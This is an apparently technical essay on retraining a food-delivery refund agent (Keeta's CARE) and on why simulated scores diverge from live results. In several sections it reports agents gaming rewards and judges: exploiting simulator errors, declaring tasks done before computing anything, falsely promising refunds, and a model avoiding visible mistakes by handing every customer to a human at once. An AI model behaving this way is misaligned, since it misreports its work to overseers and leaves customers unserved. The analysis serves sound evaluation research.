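The reviewer confirmed the Merchant B conversation as a "Bad Case". After one failed review and some corrections, the inspection of another refund conversation from the same day concluded that the agent had behaved correctly, even though the customer was frustrated, never learned the status of the refund and saw an order from the wrong restaurant. The lookup tool had returned no order, and Keeta's rules then only allow the agent to ask the customer to pick an order.

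Keeta does not count inconclusive cases as failures. The confirmed rate is therefore probably lower than the true one.

### Deciding whether the model was at fault

Before using a failure for training, Keeta looks for its cause. The model may have made a bad decision, the written rules or prompt may be wrong, a tool may have returned bad data, the inspection may have been wrong, or the infrastructure may have failed. Keeta trains the model only on failures the model caused, and the people responsible for the other components fix the rest. If Keeta trained the model on failures caused by a faulty tool, the model could learn to work around the fault and then behave wrongly once engineers fixed it.

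Fault can be hard to assign, as in the Merchant B conversation. The tool that identifies the current order kept returning the Merchant B order, so both the tool's output and the model's choice contributed to the wrong card. Keeta assigns each case by its earliest defect, so if the tool failed first, the case goes to engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later.

To find the cause of a failure, Keeta replays the conversation where possible, changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tool. If the replays don't identify the cause, Keeta labels it unknown. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often these attributions are correct, and they leave the cause of the Merchant B failure open.

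### Repairing one decision

Suppose the replays show that the tool worked as intended and the model should have noticed that the customer had just named another restaurant. Keeta cuts the log just before the first wrong decision, which here is the reply about the Merchant B order. The remaining log contains what the model knew at the time and leaves out the customer's second correction, the wrong card and the handover to a human, which all happened later.

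GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a replacement for that one reply, using a diagnosis made with hindsight. The new reply might ask the customer to find the Merchant A order in the list. It can't say that the payment is still pending, even if someone discovered this later, because the customer-service model hadn't looked it up at that point.

Jiang and colleagues give a similar example in which a tool reports only that an order has not been picked up, but the agent says the restaurant is still preparing the food. The repair can remove that claim, but it can't replace it with a status that became known afterwards. It must also change as little as possible and follow the rules in force on the day.

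A separate verifier checks, among other things, that the model was at fault and that the new reply corrects the mistake without breaking a rule. It rejects the repair if any check fails. It can't establish that the rest of the conversation would have gone well, because nobody continues the conversation after the new reply. Keeta also limits how many near-identical repairs it uses, and the final round of training had only 280 repairs.

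### How the model learns from the repair

Keeta trains the model through on-policy self-distillation, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues developed for mathematics in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026). One model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also gets a worked solution, and it calculates the probability of each possible next word at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

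In CARE, the student receives the conversation up to the cut and writes a fresh reply. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also reads the diagnosis and the repair. At each position in the student's reply, the loss is

max(0, Σ q(v)·[log q(v) − log p(v)]),

where q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token v (a word or part of one). The sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. The loss is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher considers likely.

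Suppose the student is 80% likely to report on the Merchant B order and 20% likely to ask for the right one. The teacher, which has read the diagnosis, gives these options 10% and 90%. If the two replies start with different tokens, the loss at the first token is

0.9·log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two copies start with the same probabilities and the loss is zero. Training therefore focuses on the model's faulty decision and has little direct effect on its other behavior.

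This matters when there are only a few hundred examples. Jiang and colleagues also tried two more widely used methods on the same 280 repairs, starting from V4, the fourth retrained version. Training the model to imitate the repairs word for word made it issue tool calls continuously, so they ended that experiment before the full test. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the repair over the original mistake, produced a model that handed customers to a human in its first turn. It passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the self-distilled model.

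Other researchers have also found self-distillation more stable than imitation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report that it taught models new tasks with much less forgetting. In small experiments, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds that hints mostly change a model's behaviour near the mistake, while imitation causes sharp forgetting.

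### Whether the repairs caused the improvement

Keeta's comparison shows that self-distillation was stable, but not that the content of the repairs improved the model. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether such content helps in mathematics by withholding the worked solution from the teacher. In their most successful set-up, students of this teacher did as well as or better than students of a teacher that had the solution. Most of the benefit came from letting only the teacher use an extended-reasoning mode.

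The same control wouldn't work in CARE if the teacher and student run in the same mode. Without the diagnosis and repair, the two would start out identical, and the student would have nothing to learn. A more useful control would give the teacher repairs from unrelated conversations, or a general reminder to check the rules. Jiang and colleagues report no such experiment.

Self-distillation has also made some agents much worse. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it on agents that operate apps by writing code. The model Qwen3-8B completed 15.5% of the standard test tasks before training and 7.7% afterwards, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised the figure to 30.8%. The teacher had instructions for each task, so it could act quickly and confidently. The student learned to act confidently without having those instructions, and in one run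 it declared a task complete before it had computed anything.

A customer-service model could learn to announce refund decisions in the same way. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, ranks hints as riskier the more they presuppose the solution. The solution that CARE's teacher sees is a repair that can't contain facts the student lacked, which removes the most obvious danger. Training on one reply at a time also gives errors less room to build up. But the teacher still reads the diagnosis, which may refer to things that came out later.

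### A simulated business system used as a test

Each new version is then tested in a simulation of Keeta's business. A program holds the true state of every order and refund, and only an executed action or the passage of time can change it. If the agent writes "I have refunded you" without calling the refund tool, no refund exists. If it calls the tool twice for the same request, the program issues only one refund. The program also has a clock, so it can complete a refund review that is due the next day.

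A language model plays the customer. It starts with information about what the customer wants and already knows, and gets more only from messages and cards that a real customer would see. It can show some reactions only after the agent says or shows something that would provoke them.

The simulated customer, the agent and the program that holds the orders have no access to the pass criteria. This prevents false successes in which the customer reveals a fact the agent should have looked up, or the program moves an order towards the expected result when the agent has done nothing.

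### An order marked as delivered that never arrived

One of the simulated cases starts with an order recorded as delivered, although the customer has received nothing. In a successful run, the conversation goes as follows:

1. The customer writes that the order hasn't arrived. They don't know that the system lists it as delivered.
2. The agent looks up the order, and the program returns "delivered".
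3. The agent tells the customer this, which unlocks the customer's next reaction.
4. The customer insists that nothing came.
5. The agent follows Keeta's rules for a disputed delivery.

The assessment then uses the conversation and the record of every change in the system. The agent passes only if it took all the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the order in the right final state.

Suppose the rules require the agent to open a claim before it pays a refund. An agent that says the courier is on the way without looking up the order fails because it asserted something it never checked, and the dispute never comes up in that run. An agent that looks up the order and promises a claim without opening one also fails, because the promise doesn't change anything in the system. An agent that pays immediately may satisfy the customer but fails because it skipped a required step.

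A companion case can start with the same complaint, but with the order still on its way. An agent that always apologises and opens a claim would pass the first case and fail the second. The pair tests whether the agent bases its decision on what it finds.

Whenever its rules change, Keeta generates a new set of cases, one for each situation the rules treat differently. It then freezes the set so that every candidate is tested on the same cases. If Keeta lowered the maximum refund an agent may give, the new cases would test the new limit, whereas Nubank's simulator could miss the change.

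But a test derived from written rules probably won't include situations that the rule writers didn't foresee. The simulated customers may also be easier to deal with than real ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared simulated conversations with live ones on customer behaviour, conversation length, the tools agents use or the kinds of failure.

### Why Keeta does not train against a simulated reward

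Keeta could have used reinforcement learning to maximise a score in its simulator. Jiang and colleagues decided against this because they know of no score that reliably reflects customer satisfaction, their real goal.

Live ratings are a poor reward for training the agent. Most customers never leave one, and a rating arrives only after the conversation ends. It also depends on things the agent can't control, such as a late courier or bad food. Simulated conversations have no real ratings. Some scores are easy to calculate, such as whether a tool call has the right format, but they have little to do with customer satisfaction. A language model could judge each conversation, but an agent in training can learn to exploit the judge.

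The simulator's pass-or-fail verdict is a more promising candidate for the reward, though they don't discuss using it that way. It comes largely from executed actions, much like the reward Microsoft used to train a model in ThinkingBox. Training on it could teach the agent to complete more cases. Keeta would then need another test, because a high score in the simulator would no longer be independent evidence that the agent had improved.

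A model that isn't trained in the simulator can't adapt to its flaws during training, but engineers can still bias the test by favouring versions that happen to benefit from those flaws. The last version, V5, was the best of four training configurations that Keeta compared on the same 559 cases used to report its results, so its score is probably a little too high. This bias is unlikely to explain most of the drop in bad cases, since all four configurations had far fewer bad cases than V4.

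### The conditions for replacing the deployed version

After the simulated test, Keeta runs its inspection process on the simulated conversations. It combines the two results into one score,

S = ½·[A + (100 − B)],

where A is the percentage of cases passed and B is the percentage with a confirmed bad case. A candidate must score at least as high as the version it would replace. It then serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves others during the same period. Finally, a person has to approve the release, and the previous version remains available as a fallback.

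The preference-trained model was ruled out because its combined score was 56.61, compared with 96.07 for V5. Its bad-case rate of 1.88% was slightly lower than V5's because it handed customers over immediately and so had few chances to make a visible mistake.

Averaging also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other. V5 passed 1.07 percentage points fewer cases than V4 but had 2.14 points fewer bad cases, so its score rose. The formula doesn't distinguish a refund paid against the rules from a less serious failure. Jiang and colleagues define a successful replacement as one that also commits no more serious violations than GPT-5.4, but the combined score sets no separate limit on serious violations, and they don't publish a separate rate for them.

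The live condition is less clearly defined. The paper gives no minimum result for it, and V1 became the starting point for V2 even though its satisfaction rate was eight points below GPT-5.4's.

### Results from five rounds

The table's combined score and the two columns before it come from the same 559 simulated cases. Only the last column comes from real customers, comparing the shares of four- and five-star ratings that CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 received during the same period.

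| Version | Live period in 2026 | Simulated cases passed | Simulated cases with a confirmed bad case | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
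| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Throughout | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

The fall in bad cases from 6.42% to 1.97% doesn't measure live failures. Keeta inspects live conversations, but it uses them to find training examples. Its customers and their problems change from week to week, so live failure rates wouldn't compare versions of the model fairly.

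The number of simulated conversations with bad cases fell from about 36 to 11, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. The rise in the pass rate from 93.0% to 94.1% is only six more cases and could easily be chance.

### How a better pass rate can come with more bad cases

V0 passed 93.0% of simulated cases, against 79.0% for the untuned Gemma model, but it had a higher rate of confirmed bad cases, 6.42% against 5.59%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of imitation, which left V0 unprepared for situations its own behaviour produced.

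That is plausible, but the two measures also differ in scope. The simulated test checks steps, actions and final states, while the inspection also covers the agent's language and how it treats the customer, so a conversation can end with the correct refund and still be a bad case. An agent that gets further through a task also has more opportunities to make a mistake. The difference between 6.42% and 5.59% is about five conversations, which is too few to show that V0 was worse.

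The inspection also misses many failures. The untuned model failed about 117 of the 559 cases, but the inspection confirmed only about 31 bad cases. V5 failed 33 cases and had 11 confirmed bad cases, so its 1.97% bad-case rate leaves out at least 22 failures. The rate is useful for comparing versions, but it greatly understates how often the agent fails.

It can also reward caution. The preference-trained model is the extreme example, but a small increase in unnecessary handovers could lower the rate too. Keeta monitors how often its agent passes live customers to humans, but Jiang and colleagues don't publish the figures, which would help show whether V5 made better decisions or only made fewer decisions itself.

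### What the live comparison shows

V0's satisfaction rate was 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's, a statistically significant difference. V5's was 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.47), so Jiang and colleagues claim only that V5 reached parity. That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3 points below GPT-5.4 to 6 points above.

V5 improved on V0 by 6.3 points, with a rough interval, calculated the same way, of about zero to 12.5. The live results are therefore encouraging, but much less certain than the drop in simulated bad cases. V5 did better than GPT-5.4 on late deliveries and worse on refunds and compensation, but these category results are even less certain because few customers left ratings in each category.

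In the first round, V1's combined score in simulation rose by more than a point, while its live satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. This divergence may be due to chance, because there were few ratings in the early periods, but the simulated score did not indicate that customers might like V1 less.

Across all six versions, the combined score and the satisfaction gap correlate at 0.71. With six points, the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97. Both measures also generally improved over time, which would produce a positive correlation even if the combined score could not distinguish a good version from a bad one released the same week.

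These results also cannot be used to calculate a sim-to-real gap, because the simulator measures completed cases and the live comparison measures ratings. GPT-5.4's pass rate in the simulator was 2.7 points higher than V5's, but real customers were about equally satisfied with both.

Training may not explain the whole improvement, because engineers also changed the software around the models between versions. They made each change for CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 at the same time, which keeps the comparison within each period fair, but a change could still help one model more than the other. Running V4 and V5 side by side on live customers would isolate the effect of the last round of training much better.

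It is also unclear how well the model adapts when Keeta's rules change. The training examples mix several versions of the rules, and each repair follows the version in its conversation. This should teach the model to follow the rules it receives instead of memorising them. But Keeta tests candidates only on the current rules, so it can't tell whether a newly trained model can still follow older ones. Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how well a deployed model follows a rule introduced after its training, or how long a rule change takes to reach a tested update.

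## Why training in simulation and live behaviour diverge

After Keeta's first round of retraining, the model's simulated score rose while its customer ratings fell further behind GPT-5.4's. This divergence may have been chance, but the other cases show six causes. The table gives an example of each and shows whether engineers could find the problem by comparing the simulator with logs they had set aside.

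| Cause | Example | Would the reserved logs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions would have changed | Replay predicted that a retuned streaming policy would stall more than the buffer rule, but with real viewers it stalled less | No, because replay reproduces the old policy's sessions correctly |
| Actions absent from the logs | comma.ai's older simulator gave few examples of adjusting speed, and its policies held highway speeds unreliably | No, because there is no recorded outcome to compare |
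| Hidden state | Training against *Qwen-AgentWorld* raised one tool-use score only after the team specified the hidden state and added difficulties | Only if a later step in the log depends on that state |
| False transitions | In ALFWorld, an agent succeeded in 97% of simulated runs, but only 3% worked when repeated in the real game | Yes, for actions that the logs contain |
| Unrealistic users | Nubank's simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real ones | Yes, by comparing their messages |
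| Rewards that miss what matters | Uber found misrepresented constraints in about 40% of rewarded runs | No, unless someone judges the outcome separately |

This check misses replay bias and missing actions because they matter only when a new policy behaves differently from the old one. Collecting more logs from the old policy would not help with either.

Some causes of divergence raise simulated scores and others lower them, so an operator can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount. Replay made a good streaming policy look bad, while the ALFWorld simulator made failures look like successes. Causes can also occur together. The simulated factory that finished 18 jobs instead of three had both wrong arrival times and jobs that the recording had cut off. An unrealistic simulator isn't always harmful, though. Terminal-Universe's workspaces contained many invented files, but training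 in them still raised benchmark scores.

### Sorting the causes by part of the decision process

Liu and colleagues sort the causes of divergence into observation, action, transition and reward. This helps engineers because they can design a test for each. They can misspell a customer's message to test observation, add a second tool with the same name to test action, make a tool call time out to test transition, or attach a fee to one of two equivalent tools to test reward.

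*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly small open-weight ones, on 199 tool-use tasks altered in 22 ways. Noisy observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and confusing sets of tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Failed tool calls lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Failed calls lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 29.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 37.7.

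These figures measure how much each fault lowers success when it occurs, not how much it contributes to a real sim-to-real gap. The benchmark made the first tool call fail every time. If a real tool failed on 2% of first calls, a 30-point drop would lower overall success by only 0.6 points. The reward category also overlaps with observation. Its tests changed tool names and descriptions, which the agent reads before it acts, so the 40-point drop doesn't mean that training had rewarded the wrong thing.

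Several causes in the table also fall into more than one of these categories. Replay gives a streaming policy the wrong download time, a transition error, and then the wrong throughput, an observation error. A simulated customer supplies the agent's next observation, determines how the conversation develops and may rate the result. When an action is absent from the logs, both its consequences and its reward are unknown.

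The sorting also compares two fixed environments. It doesn't account for how optimisation exploits a simulator's errors, or for changes after the operator records the logs.

### A request in another language

GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, which is a good example of an observation gap. In the same tests, which Liu and colleagues cite, Qwen3-Next-80B made fewer errors than GPT-5 in English (5.5%) but many more in Chinese (46.5%). An operator who compared the two models only in English would have chosen the worse one for Chinese-speaking customers.

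The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in the wrong language. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though far less Igbo text exists for training. This also suggests that poor understanding was not the main problem.

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent in Chinese that a parcel arrived damaged. The refund tool accepts only the English reason code "damaged", but the agent enters the Chinese word. The language of the observation leads to an invalid action, and the failure occurs in the transition, when the real tool rejects the call. A language world model simulating the tool might accept the call because the meaning is right, and training would then reward the mistake.

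Translating every value into English would not work for every system. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies the same kind of mismatch under the opposite rule, where text values should match the user's language. A real refund system might need an English reason code and a delivery note in the customer's language. Logs from English-speaking customers can't show which rule applies to which field, because both rules produce the same calls.

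### How optimisation selects the simulator's errors

Even a simulator whose errors average zero becomes misleading when an operator uses it to choose a policy. Suppose a shop tests 20 versions of its refund agent, all of which really resolve 70% of cases. The simulator misjudges each version by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The shop picks the version with the highest score, which is simply the one with the most favourable error. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner appears to resolve

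70 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 79%

of cases. With real customers it will resolve 70%. The winner of two versions would appear to score about 73%, and the winner of 200 about 84%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It doesn't make selection useless, because versions usually differ in quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of τ and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of σ, the real part of the winner's apparent lead over the average version is

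τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 3 and σ = 5, this is about 26%. The best of 20 versions then scores 81% in the simulator but about 73% in live use. By choosing it, the shop gains three points instead of the eleven predicted in simulation.

Running more simulated conversations doesn't remove the simulator's own errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that more elaborate precautions can fail too. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from policies learned from data. All but two estimated those gains with a model fitted to past data, and a simulator built from logs is also such a model. The papers that defended this method mostly relied on the model's accuracy, on randomised data, or on using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy.

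One test of the method simulated the problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. The data was designed so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The method still showed employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies of the real problem. The published gains could still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams established gains with a method that uses only real outcomes.

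Splitting the logs between two simulators doesn't protect against errors that both simulators share. If a fraud check never appears in the refund shop's logs, simulators built from different halves of those logs will both approve immediate refunds. A policy that exploits this error in one simulator will also score well in the other. Statistical corrections can make the top-scoring policy's score more accurate, but *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that they can't improve an ineffective policy.

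### Selection during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. Training can raise the simulated score either by improving the agent or by widening the sim-to-real gap. Early in training, the agent usually has plenty of real mistakes to fix. As those run out, more of the remaining ways to raise the score depend on simulator errors.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed a similar pattern with simulated walking robots. They learned a model of the robots' movement from fixed logs, trained policies in it without safeguards, and tested the policies in the original physics program. Performance improved at first, but for three of the robots it could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps.

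Simulator errors also accumulate when an agent selects an option at every step. Suppose a conversation contains ten decisions, each with four equally good options, and the simulator's estimate of each option's effect on the success rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent learns to take the option with the highest estimate, the simulator overstates its success rate by about 1.03 points per decision, or about ten points per conversation. If an operator instead chose the highest-scoring of four complete policies, with errors of the same size at each step, the chosen policy's simulated success rate would be only about three points too high.

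As the policy changes during training, it also reaches situations that the simulator was not trained on. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, describes this as a recurring failure in which simulated responses drift away from those of any real environment. *WoVR* (2026) gives a robotics example in which a learned simulator generates images of a grasp succeeding, but the same grasp fails on the real robot.

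*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an inaccurate simulator can still be safe to optimise in. It calls a simulator exploitable if the simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Among all policies whose rules can change from one step to the next, any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless the simulator or reality gives every policy the same score. The paper extends this result to other large sets of policies and finds that limiting the choice to a finite list gives no general guarantee that an imperfect simulator can keep the order right.

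This proves only that a reversal exists. The two policies might be almost equally good, or training might never reach them. The paper therefore introduces a relaxed definition of exploitation and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan without exploitation in this relaxed sense.

### When the world changes after the logs

A simulator built from logs describes the period in which the operator recorded them. Suppose the refund shop's courier introduces new status codes for 15% of parcels. The agent used to resolve 90% of these cases and now resolves 40%. Its live success rate falls by

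0.15 × (90 − 40) = 7.5 points,

while its simulated score stays the same. The gap has grown although nobody has changed the policy or the simulator. A candidate that relies less on the courier's codes might now be the better choice, but the simulator would still judge it by the old codes.

Of the seven cases, Puffer provides the clearest measurement of drift, and it showed very little. Versions of Fugu trained on months-old data did about as well there as the one retrained every day. Puffer's audience did change, so the CausalSim team could not check their predicted stall rates, but they could still check how the policies compared. Old logs may therefore still be useful for ranking policies after the absolute scores based on them have become unreliable.

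An agent's tools can change more abruptly than an internet connection does. Zhou and colleagues' *AgentRobustBench* cites bug reports that include a crash after someone updated a tool's definition and a tool replaced mid-session without notice. In one of its tests, the agent gets a message that a parameter is no longer valid and has to recover. Agents found this about as hard as other tool failures. The test measures how agents cope with a sudden change, but not how often real tools change.

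A company knows when its own rules change, so it can update the simulator on the same day, as Keeta does with its test cases. Changes in what customers want are harder to notice. The company can look for them by leaving an agent unchanged and running it in the simulator every month. If the agent's live score changes but its simulated score doesn't, something outside the agent has probably changed.

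### When each release changes the next logs

Once a retrained agent goes live, it produces the logs for the next simulator. These logs can correct an earlier error or preserve it.

Suppose a partial refund settles 60% of disputes and a handover to a human settles 55%. The old agent seldom offered partial refunds, so its logs contain only 20 of them. About one time in four, ten or fewer of those 20 will have settled the dispute, which makes partial refunds look worse than handovers. When that happens, the new agent stops offering them. The next logs then contain no partial refunds, so the simulator keeps its low estimate in every later round.

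If the 20 examples had made partial refunds look better than they were, the new agent would have offered hundreds of them, and the results would have corrected the estimate. Repeated retraining therefore tends to correct overestimates of how well an action works but leave underestimates in place.

This self-correction works only if the logs record success correctly. Suppose the shop counts a dispute as settled when the customer doesn't write again within a day. An agent that falsely promises refunds will then appear to settle many disputes, and simulated customers built from these logs will accept such promises. Cursor's live training had a related fault. It discarded invalid tool calls, which removed failures from the data for the next release.

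None of the seven cases measures how an error or a gap in the logs grows over several rounds. Kidambi and colleagues measured one part of the process by training policies on two sets of logs of equal size, one from an untrained policy that acted at random and one from a partly trained policy. Policies trained on the second set scored 1.5 to 3.7 times as high, depending on the simulated robot. A poor release could therefore produce logs that limit how well its successor performs. The result also shows that random behaviour alone doesn't make logs useful, because an untrained robot may never reach the situations that a good policy needs to handle.

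Keeta's five rounds come closest to testing the whole process, and the model did not keep getting worse. Its ratings fell early on, then caught up with GPT-5.4's. It probably helped that Keeta used other models to find failures and write repairs, because the training examples could then include replies that its own model would not have given. But a failure that leaves no visible sign in the conversation could go uncorrected in every round.

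### Varying the simulator at random

Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator with different friction, lighting or sensor noise. For a refund agent, engineers could vary delays, tool descriptions and the way customers write. A policy that exploits a flaw in one version will do badly in the others, so the method addresses false transitions, unrealistic users and the tendency of training to favour actions that exploit simulator errors. It also helps with later changes in the world if they fall within the range the engineers chose.

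Averaging scores over several versions of the simulator reduces only the errors that differ between versions. In the example with 20 equally good refund agents, suppose the shop averages each agent's score over ten simulators with independent errors of 5 points. The winner would appear to score 73% instead of 79%. If half of the error variance is shared by all ten simulators, the winner would appear to score 77%.

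Zhou and colleagues tried this method on a model with 3 billion parameters. They replaced about 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones but included no failed tool calls. The accuracy lost to failed tool calls still shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, mainly because the agent gave up less often. The loss from confusing sets of tools hardly changed, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 64%.

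Altering the training data helps more when engineers anticipate the problem the agent will face in live use. When tool information was misleading, training on altered messages and sets of tools raised the agent's accuracy from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading information in the training raised it to 30.3%.

The main drawbacks are therefore the work of choosing what to vary and the extra training. Too wide a range could also make an agent overcautious, for example by teaching it to repeat every lookup in case the first one failed. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates databases and business rules for training agents, instead varies conditions deliberately. If a rule sets a maximum of N, the database starts at N − 1, so the agent reaches the limit almost immediately.

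### Penalising actions far from the logs

Another remedy discourages the agent from doing things that the simulator knows little about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each simulated reward:

r_new(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

Here, u estimates how wrong the simulator may be about action a in situation s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL uses a hard limit instead. Kidambi and colleagues train four models of the environment on the same logs and compare their predictions. If any two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the simulated run stops and the agent receives a large negative reward.

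MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar situations. On a standard set of tests with simulated robots, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, but MOPO did better in all four tests with one of the three robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for real robots.

The penalty addresses missing actions and the selection of simulator errors. In MOReL's tests, the score in the penalised simulator never substantially exceeded the score in the original environment. MOPO proves that the penalised score doesn't overstate the real one as long as u is at least as large as the simulator's true error. In practice, researchers estimate u from how uncertain the models are or how much they disagree. But models trained on the same logs can agree and all be wrong, just as several language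 models might all treat ALFWorld's invalid "put" command as valid.

The penalty may make the agent pass up real improvements. Suppose the simulator predicts a reward of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.30 for a partial refund, and 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05 for a handover. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.50 and 0.65, so the agent learns to hand over the case. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.71 and 0.685, so it learns to offer the partial refund. The best strength varies between tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026), which penalises unreliable simulated runs of robot policies, worked best with a strength of 0.3 on two groups of tasks and 1 on a third.

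A penalty for departing from the old logs can also make the feedback between releases worse. An agent that stays close to those logs will produce new ones much like them, so the shop would learn nothing more about partial refunds.

### Correcting the simulator with fresh data

An operator can also compare the simulator's predictions with what happens after a release and correct the simulator where they differ. Long and colleagues describe WorldEvolver, which stores real outcomes and derives new rules from its mistaken predictions. In robotics, World-VLA-Loop uses a policy's failures to retrain the simulator, according to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

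Fresh data addresses false transitions and changes in the world. It also fills gaps in the logs once a new release has tried the missing actions. More data of the same kind may help less. When Long and colleagues went from 20 to 36 recorded runs, Trace2Env's prediction score for terminals rose from 64.9 to 66.4, while the cost of building the worldbook grew roughly in proportion to the data.

Correcting the simulator with fresh recordings requires continued access to the real system, and the operator learns about a failure only after it has affected customers. Each correction also changes the test. A score of 91% in the new simulator isn't comparable with 88% in the old one, so the operator has to rerun the current agent in the new simulator before judging a new candidate. Fresh recordings also don't fix a simulator that misuses them, as ordinary replay does with throughput.

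### Small randomised live trials

A live A/B test can detect the combined effect of all these causes on whatever it measures. Both versions run at the same time, so changes in the world affect both. The test's estimate is also free of the winner's curse if the operator chose the candidate before the test. If a shop instead gave 20 equally good versions 1,000 customers each and kept the one that scored highest, the winner's live score would be about 2.7 points too high.

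Detecting a small improvement takes many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 83% to 84%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 21,600 customers for each version. Detecting a rise to 88% would take fewer than 800. Simulation is therefore most useful for reducing a long list of candidates to one or two that are worth testing on so many customers.

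Comparing versions reveals little about actions that neither version takes. An operator can fill these gaps in the logs by randomising some individual actions. If the refund agent offered a partial refund in a random 5% of 10,000 suitable disputes, the shop would get 500 outcomes and could estimate the success rate to within about 4 percentage points. If partial refunds were 10 points worse than handovers, the trial would leave about 50 more disputes unsettled. That may be acceptable for a cheap, reversible action, but not for one that could cause serious harm.

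The operator can also use randomised logs to evaluate new policies by reweighting real outcomes. Bastani and colleagues call this method the gold standard for such data, but its estimates become very noisy when there are many possible actions.

A live trial can miss a fault that its measures don't cover, such as a replacement card that never ships. The other remedies don't fix a reward that leaves out an important outcome either. The operator has to find a better measure, such as whether the card arrived, and wait for the result. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a trial of 1,000 conversations contains no wrongful payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

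## What the traceability and safety claims cover

An operator that retrains an agent in a simulator may want to claim four things: that it can trace every rule and training example to its logs, that it can reproduce any run, that training can't affect the real world, and that it won't release a worse version. Each claim needs its own records or controls. Even if the first three are true, the agent can still later harm customers.

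### Tracing rules and examples to logs

To support the traceability claim, an operator gives every log a permanent identifier and stores with each rule, training example and model version the identifiers of its source logs. Trace2Env does this for its rules and demonstrations. Keeta does something similar for the conversations that trained its first model. Each stage of Keeta's data preparation could remove conversations but not add any, so every conversation in the final set came from a real exchange.

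Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite some of the agent's messages in the more natural style of human support staff. The model could not change actions, tool calls or results, but an auditor who followed a link to the log might find different wording from the training example.

Trace2Env's links cover its worldbook more fully than its simulated runs. A rule can determine a response by itself only if it meets strict conditions, and no rule in the published worldbooks met them. In the ALFWorld run with the tissue boxes, traced rules covered the rejected commands but not the "move" commands that completed the task. Long and colleagues report that the language model predicted the results of the "move" commands from its memory of the run and recorded examples. The links show what information was available to the model, but not why it gave a particular response.

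Trained weights are even harder to trace. Keeta can list the 280 repairs used to train V5, but it can't tell from the list which repair caused a given decision. To test one repair, Keeta would have to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions.

A link also can't show that anyone interpreted the log correctly. *Trace2World* (2026), which rebuilds apps from recordings of their use, checks each app through an independent review of the same recordings. Its control condition uses tests generated from the same interpretation that produced the app, so they can repeat a misreading.

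### A fully traced policy that is wrong

Suppose the refund shop's old agent could see whether a customer's account was in good standing. It immediately refunded lost-parcel claims from customers in good standing and passed all other claims to human staff. The logs did not record the account's standing, and each log ended when a human took over. Each month the shop received 600 claims from customers in good standing, of which 2% were false, and 400 from other customers, of which 20% were false.

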